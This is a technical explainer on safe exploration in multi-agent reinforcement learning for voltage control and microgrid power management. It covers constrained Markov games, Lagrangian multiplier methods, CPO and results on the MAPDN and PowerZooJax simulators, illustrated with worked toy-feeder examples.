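# Safe exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning for power grids and other critical infrastructure

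## What safe exploration means for grids and plants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller, or agent, learns to act by trying actions and observing the results. Power engineers study it for voltage control, frequency regulation, battery scheduling and restoring supply after an outage. Many of these tasks involve a large number of devices spread over a network. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device or group of devices has its own agent. Exploration means trying actions whose effects the agents do not yet know. Safe exploration prevents harmful actions, or keeps them within a stated limit, while the agents learn.

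The safety of the finished controller and the safety of the learning process are separate questions, but the literature often conflates them. A widely cited 2015 definition of safe reinforcement learning, as quoted in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024), requires safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A method can therefore meet the definition without ever protecting the system on which it learns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) sets the stricter goal of satisfying the constraints in both phases.

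### Learning by trial

At each time step the agent receives the state of the system, or the part of it that it can observe. On a grid the state might consist of voltages, power flows and battery levels. The agent then chooses an action, such as a new setting for a battery. The system moves to its next state and returns a reward, a number that is high when the step went well. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the expected discounted reward:

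$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random, including weather, demand and the policy's choices.

An untrained neural network produces more or less arbitrary actions. The training algorithm also adds randomness deliberately, because the agent cannot learn the value of an action it never takes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* that most methods of adding this randomness ignore risk. The "ε-greedy" rule, for instance, picks a random action with some small probability, regardless of what that action might do. The danger is greatest at the start of training, when the agent has little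 or no experience to guide its choices.

Violations usually become rarer during training, but they may not stop. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) compares a protected and an unprotected agent on a network with two batteries, under a constraint on the network's ability to run when disconnected from the main grid. The unprotected agent's average violation shrank as it learned from penalties, but it still broke the constraint after its reward had levelled off, so a flat reward curve is poor evidence of safety. A safe final policy also doesn't show that training was safe. In the simulated robot tasks of *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the proposed method broke a speed limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes, while the methods that learned without a model broke it far more often,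 regardless of how safe their final policies were.

### Voltage, reactive power and overloaded lines

A power network consists of buses, where generators, loads and lines meet, and the lines between them. Engineers state voltage per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% above nominal. The usual band is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., or 114 to 126 volts for a 120-volt American household supply. Narang, Mahmud and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements* that under the American standard, voltage may leave this band only infrequently and may rise no higher than about 1.06 p.u.

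Voltage normally falls with distance along a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to customers. Solar panels add power along the way and can make the voltage rise instead. The inverter that connects the panels to the grid can counteract this by shifting the timing of its current relative to the voltage, which lets it absorb reactive power to lower the voltage or inject reactive power to raise it. Reactive power flows back and forth between the inverter and the network and does no net work. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem as both local and global: each inverter can respond to the voltage it measures locally, but its response also shifts the voltage elsewhere.

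The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows how quickly excess voltage can shut down generators, which disconnect automatically when voltage passes the threshold of their protection equipment. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, 355 megawatts of generation near Granada tripped at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts tripped 19 seconds later, and 928 more a second after that. The disconnected generators also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current links to France and Morocco opened. Some equipment could have absorbed more reactive power, but it had to be switched manually and operators had no time to do so. The causes ENTSO-E lists include weak voltage control and badly set protection, but not learning controllers. Still,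 a learning agent on such a grid would be exploring near the same thresholds, and a human supervisor would have little time to undo a bad trial if a failure spread within 24 seconds, as this one did.

A line's thermal limit is the most flow it can carry without being damaged by the heat of the current. If a line stays above this limit, protective equipment disconnects it, and its power moves to the remaining lines, which may then overload too. *RL2Grid* (2025), a simulated test environment for learning agents, disconnects a line once it has been overloaded for more than two time steps. Real operators usually follow a stricter rule called N-1, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails, as *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Under this rule, an action can be harmful even if no line is overloaded yet.

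In a chemical plant or a data centre the limits apply to temperatures, pressures and flows. The learning problem has the same form.

### Two inverters on one feeder

A toy feeder shows what changes when several agents learn at once. Two inverters share a line on a sunny afternoon, and the voltage at its far end is

$$v = 1.03 + 0.015\,a_1 + 0.015\,a_2$$

Each inverter's action lies between −1 (absorb as much reactive power as possible) and 1 (inject as much as possible). If one inverter injects fully while the other stays at zero, the voltage reaches a safe 1.045 p.u., but if both inject fully, it reaches an unsafe 1.06 p.u.

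Each inverter, tested alone, would pass at every setting. But the voltage stays within the band only while $a_1 + a_2 \le 4/3$, and neither agent can check this from its own setting. If both agents explore by drawing settings uniformly at random, one in 18 joint actions (pairs of settings) breaks the limit. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other.

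One remedy is to cap each inverter at 2/3, since two actions of 2/3 bring the voltage to exactly 1.05. This requires no communication, but it also forbids some safe combinations, such as one inverter at full injection and the other idle. The gap between what the group can safely do and what each agent can safely do without knowledge of the others tends to grow with the number of agents. With ten such inverters and the same starting voltage, the cap would be about 0.13.

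Partial observation makes this problem worse. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2021), each agent observes only its own region of the network. Many studies therefore train the agents centrally, with information about the whole system, then have them act on local observations. This helps the agents learn compatible behavior, but it does not give the agent controlling one inverter information about what another inverter is about to do.

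An agent's record of which actions were safe goes out of date because the other agents are also learning. Suppose inverter 2 tends to absorb, at $a_2 = -0.5$, and inverter 1 learns that full injection gives a safe 1.0375. Later, inverter 2 changes its policy and injects at 0.5. The same action by inverter 1 now produces 1.0525, a violation, even though inverter 1 and the physical feeder haven't changed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists non-stationarity, together with limits that couple the agents' actions, among the open problems of multi-agent safety.

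### The constrained Markov game

The formal model for problems of this kind is the constrained Markov game. It contains the agents, the possible states, the joint actions $\boldsymbol{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the probabilities with which one state leads to the next, and a reward. Two further ingredients express safety. The cost $c(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ is zero or positive and measures the violation at one step. The cost limit $d$ is the total that the agents may incur on average. In the cooperative version that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, write down, all agents share one reward and one cost, and their joint policy $\pi$ should

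$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t, \boldsymbol{a}_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, \boldsymbol{a}_t)\Big] \le d$$

On the toy feeder, suppose the cost is 1 when the voltage is outside the band and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Over a long run, agents that leave the band in a fraction $p$ of steps have an expected discounted cost of $100p$, so a cost limit of 1 allows violations in 1% of steps. Uniform random exploration has a cost of about 5.6.

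Many studies subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) observes that violations persist when the penalty is small and that the agent explores too little when it is large. With a constraint, the engineer instead specifies how much violation is tolerable, and training can then adjust the weight on violations, called the multiplier, automatically.

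Definitions differ in whether each agent has its own cost or all agents share one. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs, which depend on the state and on that agent's own action. They argue that an action has a local effect first and causes trouble for other agents later. That is reasonable for cars, but less so for a feeder, where the voltage responds to both inverters at once. A cost that depends only on $a_1$ cannot capture the violation at the step where the two actions combine to produce it. A shared cost can, but it does not show which agent should change. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three robots carry one load towards an obstacle, and if all three receive equal blame, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the cost according to how strongly each agent's action affects the violation. On the toy feeder, this would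 still not determine which inverter should change, since both actions carry the same weight of 0.015 and either inverter could remove the violation alone by dropping from 1 to 1/3.

The constraint applies to one policy, but training passes through a long series of them, so the constraint alone does not protect the learning period. *TraCeS* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like others that rely on multipliers, aims to satisfy the constraint eventually, and that early exploration can be unsafe. Gu and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for an idealised version of their algorithm, under which every policy in the series keeps its expected costs within the limits. The guarantee requires a first policy that is already safe, and small updates that practical implementations can only approximate.

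### On average, with high probability, at every step

The constraint above only limits an average, so controllers that behave very differently can satisfy it equally well. Suppose two controllers each make 1,000 decisions a day. Controller A breaks the voltage limit 10 times every day. Controller B never breaks it on 99 days out of 100, but breaks it with every decision on the hundredth. Both average 10 violations a day, so the constraint treats them the same, although B's bad day might be a blackout.

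*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a high-probability guarantee as a requirement that the system stay inside the safe set for the whole period with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a period of one day and $\delta = 0.01$, controller B passes and controller A fails. Which controller is better depends on the consequences of a violation. If the violation is only a slight overvoltage, most operators would probably prefer A.

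The strictest guarantee is that no step ever violates the limit, and neither controller provides it. Providing it usually requires an extra component between the agent and the equipment, such as a safety layer or a shield. A safety layer replaces a proposed action with the nearest one predicted to be safe. A shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation according to a model. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the prediction or model.

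The weakest promise, if made strict enough, implies the middle one. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) points to Markov's inequality, by which the probability of at least one violation in a period cannot exceed the expected number of violations in it. Keeping the expected number below 0.01 a day is therefore enough to be 99% sure of a day without violations. For controllers like A and B, that means cutting the average number of violations a thousandfold.

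The safety guarantee a grid needs depends on the quantity being constrained. Jin considers limits on averages suitable for battery wear or equipment heating, but wants certainty at every step for frequency. The survey lists voltage both among the quantities that tolerate occasional deviations and, with frequency, in the strictest class. This is reasonable, since a feeder at 1.055 p.u. for a few minutes is a nuisance, while a transmission grid close to its generators' disconnection thresholds is an emergency. Still, Su and colleagues hold that most power-system constraints must be met at every instant. They also find that the field's most common method is based on multipliers, which cannot guarantee this.

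### Simulator, recorded data or live system

The harm a violation does during learning depends on where the agents train. In a simulator, a violation damages nothing, so the agents can explore freely, and the researcher can stage a rare fault as often as necessary. Most power-system studies train agents only in simulators because, as Yu and colleagues explain, conventional training cannot guarantee safe decisions on a real grid.

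The drawback of training in a simulator is the gap between the model and the real system. Suppose two agents have learned in the simulator to inject exactly as much as the toy feeder allows, $a_1 + a_2 = 4/3$, for a voltage of 1.05. If each inverter's effect is 0.018 on the real feeder instead of the simulated 0.015, the same actions give 1.054. The controller then breaks the limit from its first day, even if its training ended without a simulated violation. The agents could correct this by learning further on the real feeder, but that brings back the exploration that the simulator was meant to avoid. Yu and colleagues conclude that closing the gap will take safe training on real systems.

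A second approach is to train the agent on logs of past operation. The agent doesn't act on the grid during this phase, so it cannot cause a violation. But the logs mostly record what earlier controllers chose to do. If a careful operator never let both inverters inject full power at once, the logs contain no example of the voltage reaching 1.06 p.u., and a policy trained on them may push the voltage to that level. This mismatch between the training data and the conditions the policy encounters is called distribution shift. Some researchers instead use the logs to train a neural network that simulates the grid, and let agents explore in the simulation. Agents can explore freely there, but the simulator is based only on the logged data.

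Learning on the live system removes the mismatch, but bad trials then have real consequences. Su and colleagues find it relatively rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as the energy management of buildings. It can also be slow. Training can take millions of steps, and at one action every five minutes, a million steps take nine and a half years. Even then, the agents might never meet the rare failures that *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists among the main obstacles to practical use. Refining an existing policy on a live system is therefore realistic, but training one there from scratch is a poor choice.

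## Solar inverters that learn under a limit on voltage violations

Many studies of learning solar inverters use the same simulator, MAPDN (Multi-Agent Power Distribution Networks), which accompanies *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*. It models three networks: one of 33 buses with 6 agents, one of 141 buses with 22 agents, and one of 322 buses with 38 agents. Demand follows three years of Portuguese consumption records, and solar output follows records from Belgium. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes all three networks among its test cases.

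Each agent controls one inverter. Every three minutes it receives the loads, solar output and voltages of all buses in its region, and chooses a number $a$ that sets the inverter's reactive power:

$$q = a\,\sqrt{s_{\max}^2 - p^2}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the inverter's capacity and $p$ is the solar power it is currently converting. The inverter injects reactive power when $a$ is positive and absorbs it when $a$ is negative. In MAPDN, each inverter's capacity is 20% above the peak output of its panels, so at full sun it can absorb only about 55% as much reactive power as at night. The agents therefore have the least control around midday, when solar power pushes the voltage up most.

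MAPDN also caps $a$ at 0.8 in either direction on the smallest and largest networks, and at 0.6 on the middle one. Like the cap of 2/3 on the toy feeder, these caps restrict the agents both during and after training, but they are too loose to prevent violations.

The usual measure of success is the controllable ratio, the share of time steps at which every voltage in the network is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. A step counts as a failure if even one bus is outside this range, regardless of how far. Over a 24-hour test, a ratio of 0.9 means at least one bus is out of range for a total of 2.4 hours.

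### Penalties in the reward

The original MAPDN agents have no separate safety constraint. They share one reward, made up of two penalties:

$$r = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(v_i) \;-\; \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} |q_k|$$

The first term penalises the deviation of each voltage $v_i$ from 1 p.u., averaged over the $N$ buses. The second penalises the average reactive power of the $n$ inverters, as a stand-in for the energy lost in the lines. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1.

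Averaging over buses means that a single violation has little effect on the reward. If $\ell$ is the absolute deviation, bringing one bus on the largest network from 1.06 back to 1.05 improves the reward by 0.01/322, or about 0.00003.

The shape of $\ell$ also affects what the agents learn. With an absolute-value penalty, they keep adjusting voltages that are already within the band, which wastes reactive power. A squared penalty is gentler near 1 p.u. but may correct the policy too slowly outside the band. The MAPDN paper proposes a bowl-shaped penalty that is shallow near 1 p.u. and steep beyond the limits. In its experiments, the absolute-value penalty gave the highest median controllable ratio across seven learning algorithms on the two smaller networks. The squared penalty ranked last on those two networks and first on the largest. An engineer would therefore have to train the agents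 several times to find the right shape for each feeder, and on a live feeder each run would cause voltage violations.

The trained policies were also not clearly better than droop control, a simple fixed rule under which each inverter adjusts its reactive power in proportion to the voltage deviation it measures. Agents trained with MADDPG, one of the two strongest algorithms in the study, lost less energy than droop control on the 33-bus network. But on a winter day on the 322-bus network, they moved reactive power in the wrong direction and made the voltage worse.

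The penalty's weight is as hard to choose as its shape. Suppose an inverter gains 0.3 reward by leaving a voltage violation uncorrected, because it uses less reactive power. A penalty slightly above 0.3 per violation would be best, but the engineer doesn't know that gain, which depends on the weather, the demand and the other agents' behavior. Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, note that setting the weight by hand takes a lot of experience.

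### The multiplier method

The multiplier method lets training find the weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". The starting point is the constrained Markov game, with its expected reward $J_R(\pi)$, expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ and cost limit $d$. The Lagrangian combines them in one expression, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

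$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The method looks for the policy that does best when $\lambda$ takes the value least favourable to it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

This is equivalent to the original problem. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the cost is below the limit, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the reward. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit.

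Training cannot solve this problem exactly, so it alternates between small steps. The agents first act for a while, and the algorithm stores what happened. From these records, a neural network called the reward critic, $Q^r(s, \boldsymbol{a})$, learns to predict the discounted reward that follows when the agents take joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$ in state $s$. Its training target is the reward just received plus its own discounted prediction for the next step:

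$$y^r = r + \gamma\, Q^r(s', \boldsymbol{a}')$$

A second network, the cost critic $Q^c$, learns to predict future cost in the same way. Because the critics are separate, a change in $\lambda$ alone doesn't require relearning either prediction. The critics are used only in training, so both can use information about the whole power network.

The algorithm next adjusts the policy to raise

$$Q^r(s, \boldsymbol{a}) - \lambda\, Q^c(s, \boldsymbol{a})$$

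Finally it updates the multiplier. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a step downhill adds a multiple of the excess cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the measured or estimated cost and $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

### A worked example

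Take again the agents for whom a violation gains 0.3 reward. Let the cost be the share of time steps in violation, the limit 0.05 and the step size 0.5. The multiplier starts at zero, and the agents violate the voltage limit in a quarter of all steps. After each batch of experience the multiplier rises by

$$0.5 \times (0.25 - 0.05) = 0.1$$

After three batches, the penalty is 0.3, which exactly cancels the gain from a violation, so the agents have no reason to change. The penalty exceeds the gain only after the fourth batch, when it reaches 0.4. If each batch has 240 steps, which is half a day in MAPDN, the agents have by then spent 12 hours out of two days in violation.

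Suppose the agents now stop violating altogether. Zero violations is below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches 0.275 after five clean batches. At that level, violating again brings the agents more reward than the penalty takes away. They violate for one batch, which raises the multiplier to 0.375, and four clean batches bring it back to 0.275. This cycle then repeats, with violations in a quarter of the steps of one batch in five and none in the other four. The average share of steps with violations is 0.05, exactly the limit, although the share in every fifth half-day is five times the limit.

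Real policies change gradually instead of switching at a threshold, but researchers are familiar with the oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the multiplier lagging behind rapid changes in the policy's safety.

Other settings would not remove the problem. A step size of 5 would raise the multiplier past 0.3 after one batch, but it would go to 1.0, where the agents may become too cautious to learn. Starting the multiplier at 0.4 would avoid the first 240 violating steps, but an engineer would have to know the 0.3 already to choose that value. A multiplier that starts at zero can rise only while the measured cost exceeds the limit, so the method needs violations to learn how heavily to weigh them.

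### Two estimates of safety

Qu and colleagues applied the multiplier method to all three MAPDN networks. In their algorithm, MA-DELC, the reward covers only reactive power, and voltage appears only in the cost.

MA-DELC mainly changes the cost estimate $\hat{C}$ used to set the multiplier. Earlier methods took this estimate from the cost critic, which predicts all future cost. The critic learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can compound. If it underestimates the cost, the multiplier falls while violations continue. MA-DELC instead sets the multiplier using an additional network, trained directly on recorded costs to predict only the current step's cost. The cost critic still guides the policy.

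MA-DELC reached controllable ratios near 1.0 on the 33-bus and 141-bus networks and about 0.9 on the 322-bus network. MADDPG with a fixed penalty reached about 0.92, 0.90 and 0.75. On the largest network, this means some bus is out of range for roughly 2.4 hours a day under MA-DELC, compared with 6 hours under MADDPG. Results on that network varied widely between training runs, and Qu and colleagues suspect that a ratio of 1.0 may not be achievable there. They also quote ratios of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85 for an earlier method with a safety layer. The tradeoff was that MA-DELC used slightly more reactive power than the alternatives on the 33-bus network.

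Qu and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm one at a time:

- Without the long-run cost critic, the controllable ratio was lower on all three networks. Looking one step ahead is not enough to keep voltages in range.
- Without the one-step estimator, the ratio rose to a high level in the middle of training and then dropped again. Qu and colleagues blame an overoptimistic critic.
- Without the reward for saving reactive power, the agents used clearly more of it. More surprisingly, their controllable ratio also fell on the two larger networks, which suggests that the reward contains information that helps with voltage control.

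The cost limit was not especially strict. Qu and colleagues rescale the cost to run from −1 to 1 and set the limit at −0.5, which corresponds to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the rescaling is linear. With a cost that is 1 in every violating step, the constraint would then allow violations in a quarter of all steps. The experiments achieved controllable ratios near 1.0, which is much better than the constraint ensured.

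All these ratios also come from separate test episodes. During training, each agent adds random noise to the action its policy proposes, with a standard deviation of 1.0 on an action range from −1 to 1. On the toy feeder, the voltage stays at a safe 1.03 p.u. if both policies always choose zero. With noise of this size added and clipped to the range, one joint action in nine breaks the limit, twice the rate for settings drawn uniformly at random. MA-DELC makes the learned policy safer, but it does not protect the system during training because it has no component that checks a noisy action before the inverters carry it out. Training runs for 600 episodes of half a day each, which would take 300 days on a real feeder.

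### The choice of cost function

The cost function determines which voltage violations the agents can detect, and Qu and colleagues tested three. The Boolean cost is 0 if every bus is within limits and 1 otherwise. The step cost is the same, except that it is 0.5 when at least 90% of the buses, but not all, are within limits. The third is the mean deviation of all voltages from 1 p.u.

Liu and Wu (2020), in *Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control*, had earlier used another one. They square the amount by which each voltage exceeds its limit and add up the squares. Three invented states of a 20-bus network show how the four functions differ:

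| State of the network | Boolean | Step | Mean deviation | Squared excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buses at 1.049 (safe) | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| One bus at 1.051, the rest at 1.000 (unsafe) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0026 | 0.000001 |
| All buses at 1.060 (unsafe) | 1 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.002 |

The Boolean cost is the same for a trivial violation on one bus as for an overvoltage across the whole network, so the agents get no credit for partial progress. This matters when almost every step contains some violation. In the experiments, the Boolean cost was enough to reach a controllable ratio of 1.0 on the 33-bus network, but it failed on both larger networks.

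The mean deviation always indicates a direction for improvement, but it is almost 20 times worse for the safe state in the first row than for the unsafe state in the second. It performed poorly on the 141-bus network. On the 322-bus network, where the agents rarely satisfied the constraint fully, its performance came close to that of the step cost, which was the best choice overall.

Liu and Wu chose the squared excess because inverters sometimes lack the capacity to remove every violation, and agents should then at least keep the violations small. The squared excess is zero throughout the safe band, unlike the mean deviation, and grows with the severity of a violation, unlike the Boolean cost. However, it barely penalizes small violations.

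The cost function also determines what a given cost limit allows. A limit of 0.05 on the Boolean cost allows violations in 5% of steps. The same limit on the step cost allows small violations in 10% of steps. Applied to the mean deviation, it would allow the whole network to stay at 1.05 p.u. indefinitely.

### Exploring on the live network

Liu and Wu's method is older than MA-DELC but more ambitious. They want the agents to learn on the network they control, because utilities seldom have accurate models of their distribution networks. Each agent controls the inverters and other reactive-power devices in one area and has its own multiplier and cost. The cost combines the violations in that area with a weighted share of those in the whole network.

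Liu and Wu set the cost limit to zero. No true cost is below zero, so in principle the multiplier can never fall, and the cycle in the worked example cannot arise. But the multiplier also keeps rising as long as any violation remains, including violations the devices cannot prevent.

Liu and Wu limit the harm from exploration by having agents add randomness to their actions only at the steps they will report to the control centre that trains them. Communication is slower than control, so the agents act at every step but can send only some of their experience, and an action can't be used for training if its result never reaches the centre. In the experiments, the agents reported one step in eight. This makes exploration rarer, but each exploratory action is as risky as before, and during the seven steps in between the agents follow a policy that may still be poor.

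Two simulated experiments indicate the effect of exploring on the controlled system. In one, the agents explored on an identical copy of the network. In the other, they explored on the network itself. The table gives the squared excess in the final training episode, and in brackets how far a single bus would have to be outside its band to produce the same value:

| Network | Exploration on a copy | Exploration on the network itself |
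|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 0.0000042 (0.002 p.u.) | 0.00022 (0.015 p.u.) |
| 141 buses | 0 | 0.0028 (0.053 p.u.) |

The agents in the second experiment also received training updates less often, so exploration isn't the only difference between the experiments. Liu and Wu state that the changing multiplier guarantees safety, but their figures still do not support this for the learning period. The figures also leave out the early episodes, when the agents had the least experience.

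The alternatives did worse, however. On the 33-bus network, MADDPG agents that learned under the same conditions had almost three times the squared excess, and a conventional optimiser with an inaccurate model of the network had about 20 times the squared excess. For a utility without a good model, agents that learn carefully on the live network might therefore cause fewer violations than the conventional method, at least once they have gained some experience.

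### Later multiplier methods

Recent work has tried to make the multiplier react faster and more smoothly. The standard update resembles integral control in engineering because it responds to the accumulated error. The PID variant also responds to the current error and to how fast the error is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an update that also estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. In simulation, this reduced oscillation during training. A faster response would shorten the run of four violating batches in the worked example, but a controller of this type still makes corrections only after the cost has changed.

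A grid must also stay within several limits at once, such as those on voltages, line loadings and battery levels, which makes tuning harder. *LOCU* (2026) tested the PID variant on a task with multiple constraints, and the constrained quantities stayed reliably near their limits only in a narrow range of settings.

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, apply the multiplier method to four electric-car charging stations on a 33-bus network. Each station sees only its own bus and the adjacent ones. Over 100 test episodes, the average voltage violation was 31% to 55% lower than with three algorithms without a multiplier. The 31% reduction is the most informative because it is relative to MAPPO, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues extended. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the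 new agents also have a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a sequence of past observations. A single multiplier also covers the sum of voltage violations and unmet charging demand, so a day with little unmet demand can offset a day with large voltage violations.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) also found, in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that policies trained under safety constraints remain vulnerable to deliberate attack.

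The least favourable results come from Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, a new set of simulated power-system tasks whose creators include the first author of the MAPDN paper. In one task, twelve agents control batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus network. Under the normal limits there were almost no violations, even without any control. Pan and colleagues then tested the trained policies against a narrower band of 0.96 to 1.04 p.u. and counted the violating steps in each 48-step episode:

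| Method | Violating steps per episode |
|---|---|
| No control | 8.7 |
| Multiplier method | 7.9 |
| Droop control | 6.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty, doubled | 4.9 |

The agents had not trained for the narrower band and had encountered hardly any violations in training that could have raised the multiplier. The voltage also never rose above 1 p.u., so the test did not show how the agents handle the overvoltage that solar panels cause.

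A second task, in which a single agent managed flexible loads on a 33-bus network, gave a similar result. The agent had about 50 times as many voltage violations with the multiplier as without it, though violations were rare in both cases. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier receiving too little signal once violations become rare.

The multiplier did help where violations were common. When an agent scheduled 54 power stations on a transmission network, lines were overloaded in 36% of steps without a multiplier and in 6% with one. Shortfalls of reserve capacity disappeared, but the operating cost more than doubled, from £1.58 million to £3.50 million a day. These results fit the way the multiplier works. It is adjusted in response to violations, so it gets the most data from systems where violations are common, which are also the least suitable for live training.

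## Microgrids that share one network limit

A microgrid is a local network with its own generation and storage, such as a village with diesel generators, solar panels and batteries. When several microgrids connect to the same feeder, each can trade power for its own benefit, but the feeder's voltages and line currents depend on what all of them do together. The owners may also be unwilling to share details of their costs and equipment. Zhang, Dehghanpour and colleagues propose SMAS-PL for this situation in *Multi-Agent Safe Policy Learning for Power Management of Networked Microgrids*. It belongs to a family of algorithms that try to keep every policy during training within its limits, whereas the multiplier methods for solar inverters aim for a safe policy at the end of training.

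The test network is a 33-bus feeder with five microgrids, each with 13 buses of its own. Each microgrid has one agent, which receives forecasts of the microgrid's demand and sunshine for the next hour, in 15-minute steps. The agent sets the output of the microgrid's diesel generators, the charging of its batteries and the reactive power of its devices. Its reward is the income from selling power minus the cost of fuel and of buying power.

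An agent can independently check the limits that apply only to its own microgrid: the capacity of a generator and how fast its output can change, the charge level of a battery, and the power that crosses the connection to the feeder. The limits on the voltage at every bus and the current on every line are shared, so no agent can check them from its own settings alone.

### Constrained policy optimisation

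Researchers sometimes use "constrained policy optimisation" for any reinforcement learning with a cost limit. In the narrow sense it is a single-agent algorithm, CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ for a while, then uses the data to choose the next policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A^r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

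The reward advantage $A^r$ is the extra reward an action brings compared with the current policy's average in the same state, and $A^c$ is the same quantity for cost. The agent looks for the policy with the largest estimated gain in reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit $d$. The last condition uses the average KL divergence $\bar{D}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to cap how far the policy may move.

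The cap is necessary because both estimates are local. The data come from states that the old policy visits, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. A battery agent that starts to charge more will encounter heavily loaded lines that were rare in its data. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting error has an upper bound:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

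Here $\epsilon$ is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The bound can be very loose. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the cost limit is 1, which allows voltage violations in 1% of steps. With $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.01, the bound is 15, or violations in 15% of steps. To keep the bound within 1 of the limit, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00005. Actual violations are usually far below this worst case. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the limit in theory, but its steps are too small for practical use.

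Even this guarantee assumes exact values for the cost and the advantages, whereas the agent estimates them from a limited sample. If the agent updates its policy every 240 steps, a policy that breaks the network limit in 1.5% of steps causes 3.6 violations per batch on average. But if violations occur independently, about 30% of batches contain two or fewer, so the policy appears to meet a 1% cap on violations in those batches.

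The guarantee also requires a starting policy that is already safe, and an untrained neural network controlling a feeder rarely provides one. When no permitted update satisfies the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost. Meanwhile, the agent must keep running the unsafe policy to collect data for the next step.

In simulated tests, robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. CPO kept the cost near its limit for most of training, while a multiplier method often overshot or undershot. With a four-legged robot, the multiplier method's cost jumped at around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier could not rise fast enough. CPO avoids this lag because it calculates its multipliers from scratch at each update. Achiam and colleagues removed most of the remaining excess by adding a safety margin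 to the cost, based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

### Gradients from the power-flow equations

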